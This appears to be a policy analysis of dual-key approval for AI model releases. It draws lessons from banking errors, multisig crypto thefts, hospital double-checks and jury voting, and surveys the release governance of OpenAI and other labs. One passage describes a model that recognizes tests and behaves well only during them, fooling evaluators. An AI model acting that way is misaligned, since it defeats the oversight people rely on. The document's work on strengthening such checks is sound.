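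The court gave two reasons why dual control would have helped: a thief would have needed a second, independent set of credentials, and a thief with only one set would have created a pending order that nobody at Choice recognized, alerting the company. The second reason applies even if the second approver has poor judgment, because the order only has to be visible to someone who wasn't expecting it. A system that showed the safety committee every attempt to publish a model's weights would give the same kind of warning.

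The judges were not persuaded that dual control would have been too inconvenient. One employee could have entered an order in the morning and another could have approved it in the afternoon. Choice usually knew the date of a closing in advance, and it could have authorized more staff to use the system. Most of this also applies to AI releases, which companies plan for weeks, so the committee and the chief executive can give their approvals at different times and places before the launch.

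One of the six BancorpSouth employees who could route Choice's orders handled the stolen payment before it left the bank, and could have seen that its memo line read "invoice:equipment," an odd purchase for an escrow company. But the employees' job was to send orders to the right place, and Choice knew they didn't look for irregularities. Adding a person to a process adds a check only if that person has the task of checking and enough information to do it.

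Choice bore the loss after it declined dual control, but the outsiders who would suffer most from a wrong release of an AI model would have no say in whether to waive that safeguard.

### Three approvals for Citibank's mistake

In August 2020, Citibank made one of the largest mistaken payments in banking history, even though the payment had more approvals than dual control requires. Citibank was the agent on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them to the lenders. It intended to send the lenders about 8 million dollars in interest, but it also sent the whole principal, which was not due for another three years. The total was roughly 900 million dollars, most of it the bank's own money.

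The trial judge, Jesse Furman, found that three people had approved the payment, and the Second Circuit kept the substance of his findings on appeal in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). One person entered the transaction, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. The bank's software required them to set up the payment as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full, and then to direct the principal to an internal account. This meant changing three settings, but they changed only one, and all three people believed that was enough.

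The software warned that money was about to leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning did not surprise them. They discovered the mistake the next day.

Lenders who had received about 385 million dollars agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. Investment managers acting for the others kept more than 500 million. In February 2021, Furman ruled that they could keep the money under a New York doctrine that sometimes lets creditors keep a mistaken payment of money they are owed. The appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a running record of the case, lists settlements with all ten lenders in December 2022, more than two years after the payment.

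A shared misunderstanding explains well enough why all three approvers accepted the settings. The second and third approvers checked them against the same wrong idea of what they should be, and a fourth with the same training would probably have agreed. Nobody colluded, and the approvers need not have been lazy, though they may have relaxed because someone else was checking, as Sagan warns people do.

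A different kind of check might have worked. Someone who knew only that about 8 million dollars should leave the bank would have noticed the error from the total of the outgoing wires, without understanding the software. For an AI release, a second reader who rechecks management's checklist is like Citibank's third approver. Ignoring the checklist and trying to get dangerous help out of the finished product is more like checking the total.

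### Signatures from *m* of *n* keys

Private keys control digital assets such as bitcoin and ether. A private key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign transactions, and anyone can verify the signature without learning the number. Whoever has the single key to an ordinary wallet can move everything in it. With multi-signature authorization, a transaction takes effect only when at least *m* of *n* designated keys have signed it. A 2-of-2 wallet needs both of its keys, while a 2-of-3 wallet needs any two of its three.

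The choice of *m* and *n* involves two risks. A thief may gain the use of enough keys to act, or the owners may have too few keys available when they need to act, because a key is lost or its holder is ill. Let *p* be the chance that a given key is compromised, and *q* the chance that it is unavailable. If the keys fail independently of one another, the binomial distribution gives both risks:

$$P(\text{enough keys compromised}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

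$$P(\text{too few keys available}) = \sum_{k=n-m+1}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, q^{k} (1-q)^{n-k}$$

The first formula adds up the chances that exactly *m* keys are compromised, exactly *m* + 1, and so on up to all *n*. The second sum starts at *n* − *m* + 1 because the owners can lose *n* − *m* keys and still have the *m* they need. In a 2-of-3 wallet where each key has a 5% chance of being compromised, a thief can compromise exactly two keys in three ways, with a total probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%. The probability that all three keys are compromised is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, so the risk of theft is 0.725%.

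| Arrangement | Enough keys compromised to act | Too few keys available to act |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.116% |

The 5% figure is only an illustration, but the pattern doesn't depend on it much. Requiring a second key makes theft twenty times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of being unable to act. Adding a spare key, so that any two of the three are enough (2-of-3), makes both problems about seven times less likely than with a single key. The 1-of-2 row represents the shared cash drawer, where either person can act alone.

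The vote among Minuteman crews is a 2-of-5 arrangement. If each crew had a 5% chance of going rogue and a 5% chance of being unable to act, the risk of at least two rogue crews would be 2.3%, and the risk of having fewer than two crews able to launch would be 0.003%. The 5% rates are hypothetical, and the real ones are surely much lower, but the example shows that the arrangement guards more strongly against being unable to launch than against a rogue launch.

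A rule that requires consent from both the chief executive and the safety committee is a 2-of-2 scheme. Adding a third key and requiring any two would defeat the rule's purpose, because these keys are not interchangeable like those to a multi-signature wallet. If the chair of the board held the third key, the chief executive and the chair could release a model over the committee's refusal.

Spare capacity fits better inside the committee, whose key is already a kind of *m*-of-*n* arrangement. Under the Delaware default, a committee of four needs three votes to approve a release if everyone attends, but only two if one member is missing. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of having been bribed. The chance that bribed members can approve a release on their own is 0.048% with all four present and 0.725% with three, about fifteen times higher. Management could raise this risk by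 scheduling the vote when one member is abroad. The company can prevent this by requiring votes from a majority of all members, not just those present.

These formulas account for compromised or lost keys, but not for errors of judgment by honest approvers, who may have read the same misleading evidence.

### Ronin and the assumption of independence

All of these figures depend on independence, meaning that the compromise of one key makes the compromise of another no more likely. Real keys rarely meet that condition. For two keys with the same risk *p*, and with a correlation ρ between their failures, the chance that both are compromised is

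$$P(\text{both compromised}) = p^{2} + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

With no correlation, the result is the 0.25% in the table. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 1.2%, almost five times as much. With a correlation of 1, as when a company keeps both keys in the same drawer, the chance returns to 5% and the second key adds no security.

The Eighth Circuit relied on an assumption of this kind. It reasoned that one in every few thousand recipients of a malicious email clicks on the link, so two employees of the same company were very unlikely to fall for the same scam. If the rate were one in 3,000 and the two employees' clicks were independent, the chance that both would click would be one in 9 million. But colleagues often get the same email, have had the same training and may forward messages to each other. Dual control would still have made the theft much harder, though probably not as hard as the court's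 reasoning implies.

The loss at Ronin in March 2022 shows how wrong the assumption of independence can be. Ronin ran a bridge, a service for moving digital assets between blockchains, used mainly by players of the online game Axie Infinity. Nine validators each held a key, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. If each key had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of a thief getting at least five would be about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

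Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine keys. If there is a 5% chance that those four are compromised together, and the other five remain independent, a thief has a 1.1% chance of reaching five signatures, about 340 times the chance with nine independent keys. Ronin's risk was even higher because another organization had temporarily allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, and nobody withdrew the permission when it was no longer needed. Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could therefore produce all five signatures. The risk was back to roughly that of a single key, and thieves took about 600 million dollars.

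Nobody noticed the shortfall for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't. A bank that reconciled its accounts daily would have found a shortfall of that size the next morning.

### Bybit and the false screen

Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, lost about 1.5 billion dollars in February 2025 even though its signers kept control of their keys. Several people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, had to approve transfers from the affected wallet. Their screens showed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave control of the wallet to thieves, who emptied it.

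The formula for compromised keys does not account for this risk, because no key was in the wrong hands. Each signature was genuine, and each signer meant to approve something harmless. Adding signers would have helped only if one of them had checked the transaction another way. Some signing devices display the underlying data separately from the main screen, but that data is hard to read, and people who approve transfers every week get used to trusting the summary.

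Citibank's three approvers misunderstood accurate information, while Bybit's signers understood what they were shown, but it was false. In both cases, all the approvers relied on the same account of what the approval would do, so one error in it misled all of them.

### Separate control and separate sight

An AI company that wants two working keys should ask who could produce each signature, not just who the rule says holds it. If the committee consents through an account on the company's network, and the chief executive's technical staff can reset its password, the chief executive could obtain both signatures without the committee's agreement. The same is true if an assistant in the chief executive's office can sign for absent committee members. Ronin's forgotten permission is a good argument for giving every delegation an expiry date, since people who grant one in a busy week are unlikely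 to remember it months later.

Separate control isn't enough if both key holders see only what management shows them. A Safeguards Report written and edited by the chief executive's staff has the same weakness as Bybit's screen, even if everyone who worked on it is honest. The committee needs some evidence that doesn't come through management. It could get test results directly from the people who ran the tests, choose a few tests of its own, or read a sample of the model's raw answers instead of the summary. The outside assessors whom OpenAI has begun to bring on site could serve the same purpose if they reported directly to the committee.

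The key holders can use cryptographic hashes, a tool from digital assets, to ensure that the model they approved is the one released. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If each consent included the hashes of the model's weights and safeguard settings, the deployment software could block anything else. The chief executive could not then obtain consent for one version and release another, and an engineer who loaded the wrong file by accident would discover the mistake before release.

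Gathering independent evidence takes time, and a committee that repeated all the company's tests would need a staff almost as large as the company's own. At a bank, the second employee only compares the order with the customer's original request, which takes a few minutes. A model release has no original request to show the right answer, so the committee will have to choose which evidence to check for itself. The best candidates are the results the decision depends on most, and management should not know in advance which ones the committee will pick.

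## How far a second approval prevents wrong releases

A committee that checks evidence for itself needs money and time, and it will sometimes hold back a safe model. Whether its approval is worth having depends largely on how many wrong releases it prevents. The estimates below assume that both key holders are honest, so the only danger is their mistakes.

### Two honest approvers

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares ways of organizing decisions among people who can make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one person approves it and then another does, while in a polyarchy either person can approve it alone. A two-key rule is a hierarchy in this sense, even though neither key holder has to be the other's boss.

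Suppose a company develops 100 models, and 10 of them are unsafe. The chief executive and the committee would each approve 20% of the unsafe models and 90% of the safe ones. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

If the chief executive decides alone, the company releases 2 unsafe models and 81 safe ones. If the committee must also approve, and its mistakes are independent of the chief executive's, it approves 20% of those unsafe models and 90% of those safe ones. The company then releases 0.4 unsafe models and 72.9 safe ones.

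| Whose approval releases a model | Unsafe models released | Safe models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | 2 | 81 | 9 |
| Both (hierarchy) | 0.4 | 72.9 | 17.1 |
| Either (polyarchy) | 3.6 | 89.1 | 0.9 |

A second approval prevents four out of five wrong releases but nearly doubles the number of wrong refusals. The company avoids 1.6 wrong releases and gives up 8.1 safe ones, so the second approval is worthwhile if one wrong release does more than about five times as much harm as one safe release does good.

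The same calculation works for other rates. Let *u* be the share of models that are unsafe, *a* the chance that an approver passes an unsafe model, and *b* the chance that an approver passes a safe one. If a wrong release costs *L* and a safe release is worth *V*, the second key pays when

$$\frac{L}{V} > \frac{(1-u)\,b(1-b)}{u\,a(1-a)}$$

Whether a second key is worthwhile depends most on the share of models that are unsafe. If 1 model in 100 is unsafe, a wrong release has to cost about 56 times as much as a safe release is worth to justify the second key. If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, it has to cost about 560 times as much. For most products, that would be a good argument against a second key. Frontier models may be an exception, because the harm that OpenAI calls severe starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. If holding back a safe model cost the company and its customers $1 billion, severe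 harm would easily justify a second key at the 1-in-100 rate, but at the 1-in-1,000 rate it would do so only above about $560 billion. A second key would probably not be justified at either rate for a minor update that could not cause severe harm.

How easily the company can undo each mistake also matters. A wrong refusal usually just delays the release, so *V* is closer to the value of a few months' sales than to the whole value of the model. A wrong release does more harm once the weights are public. A committee that fears blame for a disaster more than blame for a delay will refuse more safe models than the example assumes.

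If a refusal only delays a release, management can try again. An unsafe model has a 4% chance of getting both approvals on one attempt. If management resubmitted it unchanged and the key holders judged it afresh each time, its chance of approval within five attempts would be 18.5%, almost as high as with one approver. Real key holders would remember their earlier objections, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a refusal protects the public much better if management has to change the model or bring new evidence before asking again.

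### Why not one stricter approver?

A company could also prevent wrong releases by telling the chief executive to be stricter, which would be cheaper than adding a committee. To compare the two options, suppose each approver gives every model a safety score and approves those above a cut-off. Assume the scores for safe and unsafe models follow bell curves of equal width, with safe models scoring higher on average.

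To let through only 4% of unsafe models, a lone chief executive would have to set a cut-off so high that about 65% of safe models passed. The company would then release 58 of its 90 safe models, compared with 73 under the two-key rule. The two-key rule does better because the committee's judgment contains information that the chief executive's lacks. A stricter chief executive rejects more models but is no better at telling safe ones from unsafe ones.

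This is the best case for a second approval, and it depends on the committee bringing information of its own.

### When both make the same mistake

The formula for two keys that a thief may compromise together also describes two approvers who may make the same mistake. If *r* is the correlation between their errors on unsafe models, the chance that both approve an unsafe model is

$$P(\text{both approve}) = 0.2^2 + r \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r$$

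| Correlation *r* | Chance that both approve an unsafe model | Chance that the committee approves it if the chief executive has | Unsafe models released out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 2 |

The third column shows why correlation makes the second approval so much less effective. The committee can prevent a wrong release only when the chief executive has already approved an unsafe model. With a correlation of 0.5, it approves 60% of those models, even though it would reject 80% of unsafe models overall.

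Key holders who think alike also hold back fewer safe models. If their judgments are as correlated on safe models as on unsafe ones, the second key blocks fewer of both in the same proportion, and the break-even figure stays at about five. But the committee's salaries stay the same, and most of its advantage over a stricter chief executive disappears. At a correlation of 0.5, the two key holders together release 1.2 unsafe models and 77 safe ones. A lone chief executive strict enough to release only 1.2 unsafe models would still release about 75 safe ones.

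The chief executive's and the committee's errors are probably more correlated on unsafe models than on safe ones. When the chief executive approves an unsafe model, it is often because something made the model look safe, and the same thing may mislead the committee. Their worries about a safe model may have less in common. If the correlation is 0.5 for unsafe models and zero for safe ones, the second key prevents 0.8 wrong releases and still blocks 8.1 good ones, so the break-even figure doubles to about ten.

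Shared test results are the most obvious reason both key holders might miss the same problem. Suppose that for one unsafe model in ten, the results are so misleading that any sensible reader would approve it, perhaps because nobody tested for the dangerous capability. For the rest, each key holder independently misses the problem about 11% of the time, which means each approves 20% of unsafe models overall. Both then approve about 11% of unsafe models, nearly three times the 4% expected if all their errors were independent. Five key holders reading the same results would still approve 10%, and only different evidence could bring the rate below that.

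Using the same evaluators has a similar effect even if they write a separate report for each key holder. A testing team without a virologist will probably overlook the same biological risks in both reports, so both key holders could approve a release without knowing about those risks.

AI-written assessments add a less familiar source of correlation. Test runs produce far more text than people can read, so evaluators often have a language model grade or summarize it, a practice called LLM-as-judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, so using a better grader doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

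The finding is based on multiple-choice questions, which differ greatly from safety reports, so the correlation between two AI graders of a release file could be higher or lower. It is still a good reason for the committee not to use the same grader as management. If management's grader comes from the company's own family of models, the committee should choose one from another developer.

The hardest case is a model that can recognize a test and behaves well only during it, because everyone who relies on the test gets the same false reassurance. Having a second team repeat the test would make things worse, because two matching results look like confirmation. The committee would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model failing to recognize a test, such as records of what it did when employees used it for ordinary work, or an examination of its internal computations.

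### Relying on the other key holder

The calculation so far assumes that each key holder is as careful as a lone decision-maker would be. If each relaxes because the other is checking, and approves about 45% of unsafe models instead of 20%, both will approve about 20% of them (0.45 × 0.45). The company then makes 2 wrong releases, the same number as with one careful approver, while paying for two reviews.

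This can happen even if neither is lazy. Ten of the 100 models are unsafe before review, but only 2 of the 83 that the chief executive approves are unsafe, or 2.4%. A committee that knows the chief executive has approved a model is therefore right to think it is probably safe. The committee may then read the file less closely, which would weaken the check meant to catch those 2.

Careful reading by the committee also prevents a fifth as many wrong releases as it would if the committee decided alone, because when the committee finds a real danger, there is an 80% chance that the chief executive would have refused the model anyway. If the committee knew that the chief executive had become careless, it would have more reason to be careful itself. But a signature looks the same after ten minutes of reading as after ten days, so neither is likely to notice that the other has become careless.

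### What happens when nurses check each other

Hospitals have studied double-checking more directly than any other institution covered here. Many require two nurses to check a drug before one gives it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works through the order, the dose and the preparation without hearing what the first found. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on some details, for example by saying, "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, right?" The second nurse then tends to see what the first described.

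Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) gives an average error rate in checking of about 5%. In theory, if two independent checks each missed 5% of errors, only one error in 400 would get past both.

Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking medication in hospitals has a benefit. They reviewed thirteen studies: ten observational studies, two randomized controlled trials and a randomized trial in a simulated setting. They rated three as good quality. Of those three, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the thirteen examined whether patients suffered less harm. Only three reported whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones,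 so it is unclear what kind of double-checking most of the studies examined.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient safety organization, agreed that good studies were scarce, but its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* still favors independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously. Both positions fit the evidence. Studies that mostly fail to identify independent checks can't show that such checks are useless, but a hospital has little reason to expect much from a double-check policy if its nurses rarely check independently.

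Independent checks can be rare, as they were at a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how a colleague checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except in timing, so many errors were minor.

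The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and its written policy explained at length what "independent" meant. Nurses did an independent check for 36 doses, or 1%. They did a primed check for another 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the researchers found no significant effect. Only 231 doses went without a full check, so the result was compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

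Double-checks seemed to work better when nurses chose to do them. For 1,577 lower-risk doses, the hospital left the decision to the nurse, and nurses asked for a check on 416. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the others, a statistically significant difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked most often, which suggests that they sought help when they were unsure. But nurses doing two things at once asked less often, so calmer conditions may explain some of the benefit.

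Two older comparisons also found a modest benefit. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs under double-checking and 2.98 under single-checking. The study's authors doubted that this difference was clinically important. In a simulation with errors planted in advance, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check. In some of the 14 double-checking pairs that missed them, the first nurse had raised a concern and the second wrongly offered reassurance.

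Dividing the error rate with two checks by the rate with one gives a rough idea of how many errors survive the second check.

| Comparison | Single check | Double check | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic ward study | 2.98 per 1,000 drugs | 2.12 per 1,000 drugs | 71% |
| Simulation with planted errors | 91% of pairs missed them | 67% of pairs missed them | 73% |
| Sydney, optional checks | 37 per 100 doses | 29 per 100 doses | 78% |
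| Sydney, required checks | 71 per 100 doses | 72 per 100 doses | About 100% |

These ratios are crude, and some of the differences may have other causes. Double-checking looked more effective on four wards of a Finnish hospital for adults, where it was associated with 56% lower odds of an error, though the researchers didn't define what counted as a double-check. But the worked example assumed that only 20% of the chief executive's mistakes would survive the committee's review. If about 75% survived, as in the better rows of the table, the second key would cut wrong releases from 2 to 1.5, not to 0.4.

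A safety committee might do better than a pair of nurses because it reviews few releases and can set aside days for each. Nurses check drugs many times a day and are often interrupted. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions among the main barriers, along with heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check isn't necessary. That feeling could also be a problem for a committee. If 99 models in 100 are safe, a committee could work conscientiously for years without finding anything, and its members may begin to treat the review as a formality.

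The Sydney result suggests that better wording is unlikely to solve the problem. The hospital's policy was clear, and the nurses almost always got a second person to check, but they skipped the step that was supposed to make the second check useful.

### Approving against one's own evidence

Requiring everyone's approval could also lead careful people to ignore what they have found. The political economists Tim Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made this argument about juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a conviction requires a unanimous vote, one juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt might reason that if eleven people who heard the same trial think he did it, the doubts are probably wrong, and so vote to convict. If the others reason the same way, their votes no longer reflect what each of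 them believed, and the jury may convict innocent people more often than it would if a conviction required fewer votes.

A release under a two-key rule needs every vote, like a conviction by a unanimous jury. Suppose the committee's evidence suggests that a model is unsafe. The committee's refusal changes the outcome only if the chief executive has approved the release. In the worked example with independent errors, the chief executive approves despite the committee's unfavorable evidence for 9.7 models in 100, of which 1.6 are unsafe and 8.1 are safe. So when its refusal would matter, the committee should think the model is probably safe, despite its own evidence.

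The committee should still refuse if the harm from a wrong release is more than about five times the benefit of a safe one. This is also the break-even point for having a second key, because both calculations weigh the same 1.6 unsafe models against 8.1 safe ones. If a company was right to give the committee a key, the committee is right to refuse when its own evidence is bad. The jury problem therefore does little harm when the two key holders are equally good judges and agree on how to weigh the two kinds of error.

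The pressure on a lone doubter to approve grows quickly with the number of required approvals. The doubter should refuse only if the harm from a wrong release exceeds the benefit of a safe one by a certain ratio, and each additional approver with the same error rates multiplies that ratio by 4.5. With twelve required approvals, it is more than 17 million. Even a small committee can face this pressure if it acts by written consent, which has to be unanimous. A committee of four and the chief executive make five required approvals, which raises the ratio to about 460. A doubtful member who receives the form last, with four signatures already on it, therefore has a defensible reason to sign. A majority vote at a meeting avoids most of this pressure.

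In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors vote without talking to each other, unlike real jurors and key holders. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. With either addition, there are general conditions under which no juror gains by voting against their own evidence as long as the others vote honestly. When everyone votes honestly, unanimity produces fewer mistaken verdicts than any other voting rule. Both additions suit a model release, because the key holders can tell each other what they found and a refusal normally leads to more testing, much as a mistrial can lead to a new trial.

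Laboratory evidence falls between the two theories. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a jury-like decision, with private hints about the right answer. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity, and some could talk before voting. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict even though their own hint suggested innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Group decisions fitted the prediction less well. People thus seem tempted to vote against their own evidence under unanimity, but the effect on the final decision is less certain.

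Talking helps most when both people want the same outcome. Suppose instead that the chief executive thinks a wrong release does three times as much harm as a safe one does good, and the committee thinks it does twenty times as much. If exactly one of them has unfavorable evidence, the chief executive prefers to release the model and the committee prefers to hold it back. A chief executive with mild doubts then has a reason to keep quiet about them, and the committee, knowing this, has a reason to discount any reassurance. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports Feddersen's later view that unanimity doesn't appear to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought. Key holders with different priorities will learn more from sharing test results that each can verify than from sharing opinions about whether the model is safe.

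### Making the second review independent

One easy change is to give both key holders the test results at the same time and have each write down a view before learning what the other thinks. The view should include a provisional decision, the finding that weighed most heavily, and a rough probability that the model is unsafe. They should then exchange their written views and debate them. They may well change their minds, and should say why when they do. They can still pool what they know, but the committee will already have formed a judgment that the chief executive's approval could not have influenced.

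Under simultaneous review, the committee examines all 100 models. If it waited for the chief executive's decision, it would need to review only the 83 that the chief executive approved. The 17 extra reviews seem worth doing so that the committee decides without knowing that the chief executive has already said yes.

After Sydney, it would be naive to rely on an instruction to review independently. The software that records consent could hide each key holder's view until both have filed one, so that reviewing independently takes less effort than finding out the other's view first. The software can't stop the chief executive from phoning the committee's chair the night before, but it would leave a dated document that the chair would have to explain if a problem came to light later.

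Writing a separate, independent view won't help if both approvers rely on the same misleading test. As at Citibank, a different kind of check would help more than having another person repeat the first one. If management relies on automated tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen, the committee could ask a few biologists to spend a week trying to get useful help from the model.

The company can also test whether any of this works by planting flaws in practice files, as the nursing simulation did. One flaw might be a safeguard test run on the wrong version of the model. The company can't estimate error rates from real decisions because it releases too few models and learns too slowly which were unsafe. Twenty practice files would give only a rough estimate, since a key holder who missed 4 of 20 flaws could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. It would be more informative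 to count the flaws that both key holders missed. If the chief executive and the committee each missed 4 and their errors were independent, they would both miss the same flaw less than once on average. If they both missed the same 3, the committee would have caught only one of the four flaws that the chief executive let through.

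## How AI companies divide the release decision now

A second review protects the public only if the reviewer can hold up the release. At most AI companies, everyone with a formal role in the decision works under the chief executive. OpenAI is the main exception, because a committee of its nonprofit parent's board can halt a release. By September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract that determines whether it needs the committee's approval beforehand or only has to stop if the committee objects. Until at least February 2026, Anthropic's policy required two people to agree, but both were executives.

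The last four rows of the table follow frameworks that the companies published in 2025.

| Company | Who prepares the decision | Who must agree | Who can stop or reverse it | How near to dual-key consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate, and possibly the safety committee | Safety committee can halt, board can reverse | Nearest, and perhaps the real thing |
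| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Staff, in a capability report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either signer, or the board | Two keys, both held by executives |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a safety case | An internal governance body | That body, or the board | Consent required, but from insiders |
| Microsoft | Staff, in a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Those officers, or the board | One key |
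| Meta | Staff, in a risk assessment | A leadership team | That team, or the board | One key |
| xAI | Staff, including "risk owners" | Management | Management, or the board | One key |

The board appears in every row because directors can ordinarily overrule the executives they appoint, whether or not a safety policy mentions it.

### OpenAI's decision before it reaches the committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). OpenAI Group builds and sells the models, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board.

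Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test a model and its safeguards and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can release a model against the group's recommendation.

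In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, six months before the restructuring that created the present arrangement. The framework therefore omits the committee's power to require safety measures or stop a deployment. An employee who followed it exactly would treat the chief executive's approval as final unless the board intervened. When OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, Constantin noted that most of the text dated from December 2023.

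OpenAI's other policy document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has more legal force because the company can face penalties under California law for violating it. But according to Not For Private Gain, the framework doesn't assign the Safety Advisory Group to judge thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI could presumably drop the group's review without violating the framework.

It is also unclear who now does some of the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Either way, the advisory group still relies on tests by people who work for the chief executive.

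OpenAI's most recent account, from November 2026, is the vaguest about who decides. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before it reaches outside customers. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves room for a release that the advisory group never considers. That is an odd way to describe a process in which the committee's approval is compulsory, though it could just be loose drafting in a post for general readers.

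### The committee's power to halt a release

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both asked OpenAI for commitments in return for not opposing its 2025 restructuring. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed. It confirms that OpenAI's safety committee can require measures to reduce a model's risk, up to halting its release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among that state's conditions.

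The committee can use this power even when it accepts every test result and the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, if it still concludes that the model is too dangerous to release. This is valuable because management writes the thresholds. If the committee could act only when a model crossed one, it would be checking management's work against management's own standard.

The California agreement also gives the committee better access to information than most boards get. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and that board's committees, and must receive whatever the board's members receive. The nonprofit can ask for the company's research, models and employees, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two organizations can't agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Under these terms, the committee could have its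 own tests run on an unreleased model and get results that management had not selected, though it may not have the people to do so.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty that OpenAI's deal with California envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). That seems a fair description of the committee's powers, though how active it is depends on how it uses them.

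### An approval right or a veto?

A power to halt releases is a veto, but the California agreement goes further. It provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the business that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. If every release needs the committee's approval, OpenAI already has something close to a two-key rule.

The rest of the sentence makes this less certain, because the right is to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. In September 2024, OpenAI had described that practice as a power to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, which is closer to a veto than to a right of approval. A lawyer for the company could argue that the contract gives the committee no more than this power. A lawyer for the state could answer that nobody calls a veto an approval right, and that if releases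 were already waiting for the committee in 2024, the practice was a form of consent. Both arguments are reasonable, and the wording of the contract might settle the question.

OpenAI has not made that wording public. Not For Private Gain objects that the public cannot tell what the right covers, or even whether it is still in place. OpenAI must promptly give the contract and any material amendment to the California Attorney General's office, which can therefore check whether the committee holds a key. Customers, researchers and the company's own employees can check only if someone shows them the contract.

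The scope of the right is just as important. It applies to actions "relating to safety and security," and somebody has to decide which launches qualify. A new flagship model surely does. But if managers want to give an existing model access to customers' email accounts and can call that a product decision, they can avoid asking for approval. A contract that listed the kinds of release it covered would prevent most disputes about scope.

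The committee's authority could also change, because it comes from a written decision of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024, and boards can generally revise their own decisions. The agreement requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before any material change to that authority but sets no minimum notice period. The state negotiated a more detailed procedure for moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California. OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice of a move, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the plan.

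OpenAI would still arguably breach the agreement if it abolished the power altogether, because under the agreement the committee "will continue to have" it. The state could take such a breach to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The committee is therefore better protected than an ordinary board committee, although the board that created it could probably narrow its role with notice.

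### How the committee has used its power

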